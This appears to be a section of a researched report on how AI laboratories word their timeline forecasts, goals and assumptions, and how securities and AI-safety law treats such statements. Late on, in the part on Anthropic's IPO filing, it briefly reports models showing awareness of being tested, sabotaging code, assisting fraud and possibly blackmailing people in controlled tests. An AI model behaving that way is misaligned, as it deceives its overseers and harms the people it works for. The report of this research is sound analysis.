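The standard of a few days' work and the restriction to specific tasks were public six months before the deadline, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI invented an easy definition once it had seen the results. But the company mentioned neither in October 2025, when its goal was too vague for outsiders to test. The final definition also doesn't specify the number of chips, and it includes human direction where Heaven's summary had "autonomous".

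The post gives better evidence that OpenAI uses its agents heavily than that they do the work of an intern. By mid-August the research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Both figures measure effort, so they rise even when an agent spends three days on a useless experiment.

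Success rates would be more useful, and OpenAI reports that these rose between January and July, though it calls its measurements preliminary. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the definition, since human interns also need help. But the definition covers tasks of up to a few days, and the text of the post gives no success rate for tasks that long.

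Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published its own assessment. The 2023 goal was better in this respect because success required convincing outsiders. The article opens by recalling that Altman had said OpenAI "would have" an intern by September 2026. This treats the goal as a prediction that came true, although Altman had said just over ten months earlier that the company might totally fail at it.

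Some reports of the September claim kept its qualifier. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had succeeded "according to its own metrics", and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* attributed the claim to the company in its headline. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* and Jungco's (2026) *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* presented the milestone as fact in their headlines and attributed the claim to OpenAI only in the article text.

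OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward its second goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and that it would slow down or stop if it could not make its systems safe enough. It had recently paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. The 2028 goal is therefore conditional, since OpenAI could miss it by choosing to delay for safety.

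### What the documents leave open

None of these texts settles what OpenAI believed when it published its dates. The company has not said what chance of success its leaders saw in July 2023, and Leike's 85% was his own estimate and concerned a different question. The word "we" in an announcement may stand for a view that everyone shared, a compromise, or a sentence that two people wrote and others approved.

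The executives may have meant to provide the missing compute and changed their minds, never meant to provide it, or thought that other teams' work would count. If they never meant to provide it, the pledge was insincere, and a lie on Marsili's account. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting chips became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, tried and failed to remove Altman. Another source said the team had trouble from the start. If that source is right, a later change of mind cannot be the whole explanation, but the team might also have been a low priority simply because it was new and had few experiments ready to run. OpenAI's compute budget for the second half of 2023 would be better evidence of its intentions than any of its public statements.

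The success OpenAI claimed in 2026 is also weak evidence about what it believed in 2025. Suppose one executive had privately given the intern a 90% chance of arriving on time, and another 30%. Both could have approved Altman's word "plausible" and helped to write the September post. Even if outsiders agreed that OpenAI had met the goal, that result would be only three times as likely under the first estimate as under the second.

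OpenAI could make the March 2028 date more informative by publishing now its probability of meeting the goal, the tests a system would have to pass, and the name of someone outside the company who will judge the result.

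## Anthropic's forecast and the assumptions laboratories publish

OpenAI called its dates goals, but in March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said it expected "powerful AI" to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have also published assumptions about how AI will develop or how hard alignment will be. Readers should be able to tell Anthropic's expectation from these assumptions, but its date came from an essay that assumed powerful AI would come soon.

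### From "could" to "we expect"

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system "could come as early as 2026", but added that "there are also ways it could take much longer". Because he wanted to write about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, he set the question of timing aside and assumed "for the purposes of this essay" that it would arrive reasonably soon.

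Five months later the company sent recommendations to the White House, which was preparing a plan for AI. In that submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a summary on its website, the company wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this forecast to Amodei's essay.

Amodei's own claim was weaker. The summary changed his "I" to "we" and his "could" to "expect". It also turned his earliest date into roughly the expected one and left out the possibility that powerful AI could take much longer. Someone who gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 can honestly write that it "could" arrive by then, but not that they "expect" it to.

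The submission also contained a bolder sentence: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration's term ends in January 2029. A company that is sure powerful AI will be built by then probably also sees a fair chance of it by early 2027, so the two texts differ less than their best-known sentences suggest.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, used the narrower dates in a *Politico* interview the same month, which suggests that the company's leaders had them in mind, though an editor may have just shortened the claim for the website. Simon Willison's blog post on the interview quotes Clark as saying "we have this notion" that powerful AI will arrive around the turn of 2027. "Notion" is looser than "expect", but Clark also uses "we".

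Willison, a programmer, says he tends to ignore such statements from laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence policy. Anthropic had a motive to give a near date, which made its requests for tighter export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 more urgent. But if it had only wanted urgency, it could have chosen a date that was harder to check.

### Making the forecast able to fail

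In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organization, tried to state the forecast precisely enough to be proved wrong. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI would be able to do three things:

- run all or nearly all of an AI company's research and development, at least about as fast as people would;
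- do nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps not all at once, for lack of computing power.

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. This test is generous to Anthropic, because he would normally take "early 2027" to end in April, and a system that managed only one of the three would leave the question open. He thinks the first is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait, because the forecast is about when someone builds powerful AI, and the company that builds it could keep it secret for a while.

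He could not work out how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" suggested a probability above 50%, but Anthropic and Amodei had elsewhere used "could" and "pretty well on track", which suggested more like 25%. He settled on about 50% for the sake of argument, though his own estimate was 6%.

Uncertainty about the probability Anthropic gave to powerful AI arriving by July 2027 limits how well the outcome can test its forecast against Greenblatt's, which was 6%. If powerful AI has not arrived by then, the result will favor Greenblatt's forecast over a 50% forecast by less than two to one, and over a 25% forecast by only about five to four. If it has arrived, the result will favor the 50% forecast over his by more than eight to one. Greenblatt warns against concluding too much from a single miss, though he thinks Anthropic should admit it if its forecast turns out wrong.

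Earlier checkpoints would help. Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, by September 2025 at the latest, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt believed that the 90% prediction had not come true, though he called the situation complicated. He also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40%, while it was probably writing most of the code they kept.

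Greenblatt knew of no other checkpoints from Anthropic, so he made his own. He took *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast AI progress, and compressed it to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. On this schedule, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September, and can do all their work by December. Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look more like the schedule's March 2026. He also committed to raising his 6% estimate to perhaps 15% if June 2026 matched the schedule. Anthropic never endorsed these checkpoints, so it would not have to revise its forecast if progress fell short of them.

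Greenblatt called the forecast Anthropic's official prediction but did not assume that most employees shared it. He knew of nobody there except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many expected it only somewhat later. In Broncano-Berrocal's terms, the company may have had an authorized belief in the date but not a dominant one.

He suggested that readers who dislike talk of a company's beliefs can replace "Anthropic" with "Dario". That works for most of his argument, but Amodei and the company are answerable for different things. If Amodei left Anthropic, the company would still have a forecast on its website, whatever he personally expected.

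### What became of the date

According to Redwood Research, Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like this view. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further, and said he had already written this in the first essay. The wait is about the same in both essays, but the date is later. One to two years from October 2024 is around 2026, while one to two years from January 2026 is between early 2027 and early 2028.

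Amodei then premised the new essay on "a decent chance" that powerful AI comes in one to two years, and "a very strong chance" that it comes in the next few. Early 2027 is at the near end of the first period, so this is weaker than "we expect". The assumption is also unusual because it is itself a forecast. Amodei supported it by noting that AI systems have improved predictably with more computing power and training, and that Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next model.

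Later in the essay he asks readers to suppose that a country of 50 million geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should do. A reporter who quoted only the number and the year would make this thought experiment look like a prediction.

In May 2026, Clark forecast a different milestone in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), giving a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He did not expect this in 2026, though he thought someone might demonstrate it with a smaller model within a year or two. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he called it "more likely than not" and said "my prediction", whereas in March 2025 he had said "we".

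Clark's new forecast still bears on the old one. If Greenblatt is right that powerful AI could automate AI research, then powerful AI cannot be more likely than automated AI research by any given date. If Clark still gave powerful AI a 50% chance by July 2027, he would have to give automated research at least 50% by then, and a total of 60% by the end of 2028 would leave at most ten percentage points for the next eighteen months. That is possible, especially since he said "60%+", but it is more likely that he now expects powerful AI later, or that he uses the term for something less capable than Greenblatt does.

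Anthropic's new research institute wants to work out how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems suddenly improve at great speed. Axios took this as evidence of what Anthropic believes, commenting that laboratories do not draw up fire drills for problems they think are decades away. That may be true, but offices hold fire drills without expecting a fire. The institute's aim shows that Anthropic accepts the possibility as a premise for planning, which it could do even if it put the probability at only 5%.

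Greenblatt has moved in the opposite direction from Amodei. Part of his case for 6% had been a trend measured by METR, a research group that estimates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete half the time. The trend pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and by May, Clark was already citing about 12 hours. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

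He also explained his mistake. On programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he had expected AI to handle work about four times as long as on METR's tests, but the real figure seemed to be about twenty times. He gave no new probability for powerful AI by early 2027.

Clark's 60% and Greenblatt's 30% have the same deadline but slightly different milestones. Clark's is a system that could plausibly build its successor. Greenblatt's is harder to reach, since a company would have to be able to fire everyone working on AI research and slow down by only about 5%.

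The two sides also disagree about what has already happened. AI Futures, a forecasting group, reports that staff in an internal Anthropic survey of April 2026 estimated an average fourfold speedup from AI, while Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labor was 1.7 times. If the staff were right, Anthropic was ahead of the fast schedule that Greenblatt had drawn up for it. Even his own figure is close to what he had forecast for engineers alone at the end of the year. In the title of a later post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt says he would radically shorten his timelines if the fourfold gain were real. Part of the argument about early 2027 therefore now depends on how well people can judge their own productivity.

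Anthropic's official web summary of March 2025 still gives the original date, with no note of revision, while the company's chief executive has published a wider range. A short correction would clarify which one Anthropic endorses. July 2027 remains a reasonable time to check, although if laboratories slowed down, as Amodei urged in September 2026, a late arrival would be weaker evidence of how good the forecast was.

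### Three scenarios without odds

Anthropic was more explicit about its uncertainty in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), where it described three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe:

- In the optimistic scenario, methods that already exist are largely sufficient.
- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it.
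- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control systems that are broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build them.

Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three scenarios, although elsewhere in the same text it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. Instead, it described what it would do in each case. In the pessimistic scenario, for example, it would collect evidence that safety methods cannot prevent disaster, and raise the alarm.

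The company offered little evidence for choosing among the scenarios, because it presented the choice as an open question for research. But it warned that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. Like Bratman's builder, it therefore proposed to plan for the bad case, and to act as if it might be in that case until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

The warning makes the assumption hard to revise. If today's models behave well in both the best and the worst scenario, their good behavior is poor evidence for either. Anthropic did not specify what evidence would be enough, so an outsider can't tell when the company should drop the precaution.

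### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a long paper on preventing severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. Its researchers set out five assumptions behind their approach:

1. For now, developers will keep building advanced AI in broadly the current way, by training large models with more and more computing power.
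2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it is plausible by 2030.
4. AI that automates research could speed up its own further development.
5. Progress will be roughly continuous, meaning no large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go in. It could still be very fast by the calendar.

None of these has a numerical probability, and "plausible" in the third could mean 10% or 60%. For the second assumption, the researchers offer as evidence AI that already beats the best people at narrow tasks, and for the fifth, the record of past progress. They are defending these assumptions as true, which by Townsend's standard makes them look like beliefs, despite the heading. But the date in the third only gives the researchers a reason to prefer safety measures they could put in place quickly, and that reason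 holds even if 2030 is unlikely.

If progress is continuous, as the fifth assumption holds, the researchers can test their methods on each new generation of models and catch faulty assumptions before the stakes are much higher. This is a sensible way to check the other four assumptions, but it cannot protect against an error in the fifth, because if capabilities jump, the tests will come too late.

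### Public goals that are not commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of rules for managing the dangers of its models. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, requires the company to publish a roadmap of planned safety work. Anthropic describes the roadmap's aims as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its progress toward them.

The company has thus committed to reporting on its goals but not to reaching them. It can miss a goal and publish a bad grade without breaking that commitment, but it can't quietly delete the goal. Leike accepted a similar duty for the four-year alignment goal, but only in an interview, whereas Anthropic put it in a company policy. As with OpenAI's research intern, however, the company judges its own results.

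Readers who want to plan around these goals, such as a government deciding whether to regulate, would also need to know how likely the safety work is to be finished in time.

### A test for the wording

One way to tell these statements apart is to add "though we think it unlikely" to each and see whether it then contradicts itself. The table applies this test to simplified versions of the wordings above, with X standing for the outcome.

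| Wording | Can the writer add "though we think it unlikely"? | What would count against the statement |
|---|---|---|
| "We expect X by early 2027." | No | X does not arrive by then. |
| "We put the chance of X at 60%." | No | Over many such forecasts, far more or far fewer than 60% come true. |
| "X could come as soon as 2026." | Yes | Very little, apart from proof that 2026 was never possible. |
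| "For the purposes of this essay, assume X comes soon." | Yes | The essay is no use to anyone unless X comes soon. |
| "X is one of our public goals." | Yes | The organization never seriously tries. |

"Plausible" is a borderline case. "X is plausible by 2030, though we think it unlikely" is consistent, but many readers would take the second half as retracting the first. A writer who has a probability in mind, such as 20%, should state it.

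Google DeepMind's list shows that the word "assume" is not decisive either. A stated purpose is a much better sign, because readers then know where the assumption stops applying. Amodei gave one in 2024 with "for the purposes of this essay", but neither of Anthropic's March 2025 texts repeated the phrase.

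## How securities law treats goals, forecasts and assumptions

A company that misses a date it gave the public usually loses only credibility. But shareholders who lost money can sue, and a judge must then decide what the company's words committed it to. American courts have done this for decades, mostly with sales forecasts and factory schedules. Their tests became more relevant to AI in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

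### The safe harbor of 1995

In the early 1990s, shareholders often sued companies that missed their own projections, which gave managers a reason not to publish any. Congress responded in 1995 with a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which a company owes private plaintiffs no damages for a "forward-looking statement" that turns out wrong. According to the law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), the law developed to encourage companies acting in good faith to share projections without fear of open-ended liability.

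The statute, U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, defines these statements broadly, to include financial projections, management's plans and objectives for future operations, and the assumptions underlying either. "We expect to sell a million robots", "our goal is to sell a million robots" and "we assume that demand for robots will double" can all qualify, so a company seldom has to tell the court whether it was predicting or planning.

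A speaker can gain protection for a forward-looking statement in either of two main ways. The speaker can label the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could change the outcome. The statement is also protected if the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading. When the speaker is a company, the plaintiff has to prove that an executive officer who made or approved the statement actually knew this.

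The second route resembles Lackey's belief condition for lying, since it protects a sincere speaker even if the forecast is foolish. The first route contains no reference to belief, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in 2010 that adequate warnings protect a forward-looking statement regardless of what the speaker knew. Under that ruling, an executive could publish a target she knew was hopeless and still avoid liability in a private lawsuit if her warnings were adequate.

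Much then depends on what makes a warning meaningful. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a medical products company missed its growth forecasts after publishing a list of specific risks. The Seventh Circuit let the case proceed because it could not tell whether the list included the risks that the company itself had thought most important. An article from the law firm Paul, Weiss explains that under *Asher* the plaintiffs could demand internal documents to find out, unless the company had named the risk that materialized. Some commentators feared that companies would stop publishing forecasts, but the article reports that this did not happen.

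The test in *Asher* is also a good one for a laboratory's caveats. OpenAI's "we may totally fail" is honest but identifies no cause of failure. A warning that the automated researcher depends on a data center opening on time would help readers know what to watch, and would be more useful still if the company's managers considered that the main danger.

The safe harbor imposes no duty to update a forecast. Other rules sometimes require a company to correct what it has said, but liability depends mainly on what the company knew when it spoke. Securities law would therefore be little help to a reader who wanted Anthropic to revise its 2025 forecast of powerful AI.

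### Tesla is "on track"

The Ninth Circuit applied the safe harbor to a dated goal in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021). In May 2017 Tesla said it was "on track" to make more than 5,000 Model 3 cars a week at some point in the fourth quarter. It made only 260 in the third quarter, and in November it postponed the target. Shareholders sued, alleging that employees had told Elon Musk, the chief executive, that the company could not reach the target in time.

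The court ruled for Tesla. The target was plainly an objective of management. The shareholders argued that "on track" was different because it described the factory's current state. The court answered that any announced goal implies that the company thinks it can reach it from its current position, so "on track" only restates the goal. It applied the same reasoning to the company's assurance that it knew of no problem that would make the target impossible.

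A statement falls outside the safe harbor only if it adds a concrete fact about the present or past. In an earlier case about the software company Quality Systems, the same court held that a company could not protect a false description of its current sales pipeline by attaching it to a forecast. By this standard, "we are on track for an automated researcher" is only a goal, but "our agents now complete 70% of the tasks that take a person a day" is a claim about the present, and the safe harbor would not protect it if it were false.

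The court is correct that someone who states a goal implies that they think it is possible. But a project manager who says a project is on track usually means that it has met its milestones so far, and someone who has missed every milestone can still have the goal. The decision therefore lets companies use "on track" more loosely than ordinary readers would expect. An investor or reporter who hears the phrase should ask which milestones the company has met.

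### Companies selling shares for the first time

The safe harbor covers only companies that file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A parallel provision for lawsuits under the Securities Act of 1933 is limited in the same way. OpenAI was a private company when it announced its research goals in October 2025, so it did not have this protection.

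Companies outside the safe harbor can still use an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings can keep an optimistic statement from misleading investors. The best-known case concerns bonds that Donald Trump's companies sold in 1988 to finish the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus said the sellers believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also warned that the casino had no operating history and faced strong competition. Bondholders sued after the casino got into trouble. The Third Circuit rejected their claims in 1993, reasoning that no reasonable investor could have read the statement of belief without the warnings. The court added that a vague disclaimer would not have been enough.

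Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers in a public offering sue over untrue or misleading statements in the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how this applies to opinions.

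Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. Its registration statement said that "we believe" its contracts with drug makers and others complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. An appeals court had let the claim proceed on the basis that the opinion was wrong, whether or not Omnicare had sincerely held it. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. As Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability* (2015) explains, an opinion can create liability in these ways:

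- The speaker does not hold it.
- It contains a supporting fact that is untrue. If a manufacturer believes its televisions have the sharpest picture "because we use a patented technology", it must actually use one.
- It omits facts about its basis, and the omission misleads a reasonable investor.

The last of these goes furthest beyond asking whether the speaker is sincere. In the court's example, a company that has not consulted a lawyer writes that it believes its conduct is lawful. The belief may be genuine, but investors will assume that somebody checked. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) summarizes the test as whether the omitted facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement.

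A company does not have to report every doubt. In the court's hypothetical, one junior lawyer questions a practice and six senior colleagues approve it. Leaving out the junior lawyer's view would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if that lawyer turned out to be right. A company that says "we believe" therefore suggests that it has looked into the matter as readers would expect for a statement of that kind, but it does not assert that everyone agrees.

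The approach in *Omnicare* would improve many announcements about AI. A laboratory that writes "we believe alignment is solvable in four years" may have based the figure on a long internal study or picked it in a ten-minute meeting. *Omnicare* might require the laboratory to disclose which if the claim appeared in a registration statement, whereas the philosophical accounts of group belief include no such requirement.

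### Whose knowledge counts

*Omnicare* leaves open whose belief makes "we believe" true. Judges disagree about this too, though they have to decide it in the cases before them.

The view most favorable to plaintiffs comes from a criminal case. The Bank of New England failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and in 1987 the First Circuit approved telling the jury to add up what the bank's employees knew. Under that instruction, if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

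Most courts reject such adding up in securities fraud cases, where the plaintiff must prove that the company meant to deceive or was reckless. In 2004 the Fifth Circuit said that judges should look at the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it. Suppose a company's computing team knows that a data center will open in June 2028, and its research team knows that an automated researcher needs that data center. Nobody has put the two facts together when the company announces March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher. Under the First Circuit's rule the company knew that its date was impossible, but under the Fifth Circuit's it probably made an honest mistake.

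The Fifth Circuit's rule seems fairer for fraud, because a company whose employees never shared what they knew has been careless but has not deceived anyone. The danger is that managers will keep the teams apart on purpose. In a separate fraud case against Omnicare in 2014, the Sixth Circuit listed the people whose state of mind counts when deciding whether a company committed fraud. They include people who drafted or reviewed the statement and senior managers who knowingly let it stand. The list would therefore include the executive in Hyska's opioid case, who kept the board and the spokesperson uninformed, if he let the false answer stand.

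Plaintiffs can sometimes show that a company knew a statement was false without identifying a guilty person. In 2008, Judge Richard Posner gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none. A court could infer that the company knew the claim was false, because someone senior enough to know the truth must have approved so dramatic an announcement. A forecast rarely allows this inference, because executives can sincerely disagree about what will happen in 2028.

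The safe harbor for forward-looking statements is stricter than any of these rules, because only the knowledge of an executive officer who made or approved the statement counts. These officers play much the same role as Tuomela's operative members. The rule also gives officers an incentive not to ask for internal estimates that might embarrass them.

### One goal under three sets of facts

Suppose a company publishes the sentence "Our goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028", which is close to the goal OpenAI announced in 2025. The sentence appears either in an established public company's annual report, with specific warnings, or in an IPO prospectus. The internal facts below are invented.

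| What the company knows | Annual report with warnings | IPO prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Its leaders give the date a 30% chance, and have assigned staff and money to it. | The safe harbor protects the company. | The company is probably safe if it explains how uncertain the date is. |
| Its research heads say 2031 is the earliest possible date. The chief executive sincerely disagrees. | The safe harbor probably protects the company, as it did Tesla. | Leaving out the research heads' view may mislead investors. |
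| The chief executive has privately dropped the goal and moved the staff to other work. | The company is at risk, because it no longer has the goal. | The company is at risk for the same reason. |

In the first case, a 30% chance of meeting the date is enough for the goal to be real. If the prospectus said "we expect" instead, the statement would be an insincere opinion under *Omnicare*, because the leaders think the company will probably miss the date. The annual report could use the same wording with less risk in the Ninth Circuit because of the warnings.

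The second case depends on who disagrees. A single junior researcher with doubts would resemble the junior lawyer in *Omnicare*. But investors would expect the company to consult its heads of research, so their unanimous view is part of the basis for the date. The company could protect itself by stating in one sentence that its senior researchers consider 2031 more realistic and why the chief executive disagrees.

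The third case shows a limit to treating goals as statements about the future, because a laboratory that says its goal is to have an automated researcher in 2028 also implies that it is trying to build one now. A plaintiff could argue that "our goal is" falsely described the company's current plans, and that no warning about future delays corrects this. That seems the better reading, though a court might still treat the whole sentence as a statement about a future objective. The plaintiff would also have to show that the goal mattered to investors, and might have to prove that exposure of the false statement caused a loss.

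### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026. It said at the time that this gave it "the option to go public" and that the offering would depend on market conditions. A week later, OpenAI also described its filing as an option. It said that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", but that filing gave it the option to go sooner, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. Neither company gave a date that it could miss. OpenAI's draft was also confidential, so the public could not compare it with the prospectus Anthropic later released.

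Anthropic made its filing public on October 26 and amended it on November 2, and its shares began trading on November 19. The offering was the largest on record, at $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Because it was an IPO, the statutory safe harbor did not cover the forecasts in the prospectus.

Anthropic is more careful about dates in the filing than it was on its website in March 2025. The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, which is based on a draft, describe what powerful AI can do but not when it will arrive. The company comes closest to a timeline in an amended filing. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic wrote that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated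 progress driven by AI, though it had not found that any current model exceeded it.

In 2025 the company had written "we expect", but in its prospectus for investors it wrote only "may". The company may have changed its mind, but concern about legal liability would explain the weaker wording equally well. A prospectus is therefore poor evidence of a company's best estimate.

The filing also describes plans that depend on AI improving itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves such self-improvement. UA.News reports that the company does not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight. This statement is useful to outside readers because it describes what the company now expects of a named system, and the company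 would have to explain any change.

### Ninety-three pages of warnings

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which went public in June. Anthropic's risk factors include ordinary concerns such as keeping staff, as well as the possibility that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that they also include Amodei's reputation.

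The length of the risk section shows less about Anthropic's fears than it might seem. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A company can add a warning in a few lines and may be sued if it leaves one out. Two companies could publish the same sentence about human extinction even if one thought the chance was one in a million and the other thought it was one in five.

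Some of the warnings are much more informative than that. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes the draft's warning that models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This is a specific reason to discount the company's safety results. UA.News reports that Anthropic also admits it has not always recognized at once when its model development was speeding up. The company is describing something that has already happened, so investors can ask when it happened and what changed.

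Calling a risk hypothetical can mislead readers if it has already occurred. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over warnings that privacy failures could harm its business. According to the complaint, when Alphabet issued those warnings it had already discovered a flaw that exposed users' data on the Google+ network.

Anthropic's warning about blackmail raises a similar question. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* says that the passage is about advanced future systems and does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. But Hindustan Times reports that the company's own research had found models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in controlled tests. A lawsuit on this ground would probably fail, because behavior in an artificial test is not harm to a customer, and Anthropic has published research of this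 kind. Still, an investor who read only the word "could" would underestimate the evidence the company already has.

The filing also says that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk. This reports a belief of some members without making it the company's own. thezvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A lawyer may regard such a sentence as full disclosure even if a worried employee regards it as an understatement.

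On safety goals, thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow the frontier of AI only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei sounded firmer on the first day of trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as the company needs to be confident that they are safe. The statements are compatible if he meant only Anthropic's own systems. He could properly make that promise because the company controls those systems, but a breach would be hard to prove because the company also decides when it is confident enough.

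### Rules for people who own no shares

Securities law gives companies reason to state their assumptions, explain the basis for their opinions and name specific risks, all of which would help any reader of a laboratory's announcements. But the law compensates investors for lost money. A hospital that relied on a false claim about a model's safety, or a town harmed by an accident, could not sue under these rules unless it had also traded the company's shares. Investors might even object more to a costly delay for safety than to a hasty release.

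California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, comes closer to protecting the public. It forbids developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The possible causes include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, but the public cannot sue under this provision.

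SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Executives who claim "minimal risk" because they sincerely reject their safety team's higher estimate may not be lying, but they would also need a reasonable basis for rejecting it. A general belief that the safety team is too pessimistic would probably not be enough. This standard is better for public safety than the safe harbor's actual knowledge test, because executives do not benefit from remaining ignorant.

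SB 53 would not cover most statements about timelines, because a date for building an automated researcher is not in itself a claim about catastrophic risk. It might cover "We will solve alignment before we build superintelligence", because that statement describes how the company will manage such a risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements in or about the safety documents it required. That wording would have given a careless executive more protection from liability than California's SB 53 does. The state then agreed to rewrite the act along the lines of SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

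The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explicitly requires forecasts. In its safety chapter, signatories agree to define levels of severe risk and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

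A signatory would find it hard to satisfy this request with a goal. If OpenAI's automated researcher would reach a new level of risk, the company would have to estimate when it will have one, regardless of its announced target date. But signatories send these documents to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to deal with the risks. The AI Office may therefore know that a company's forecast is 2030, while the public and most of the company's own staff have heard only the goal of 2028.

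## Engineering organizations that stopped questioning an assumption

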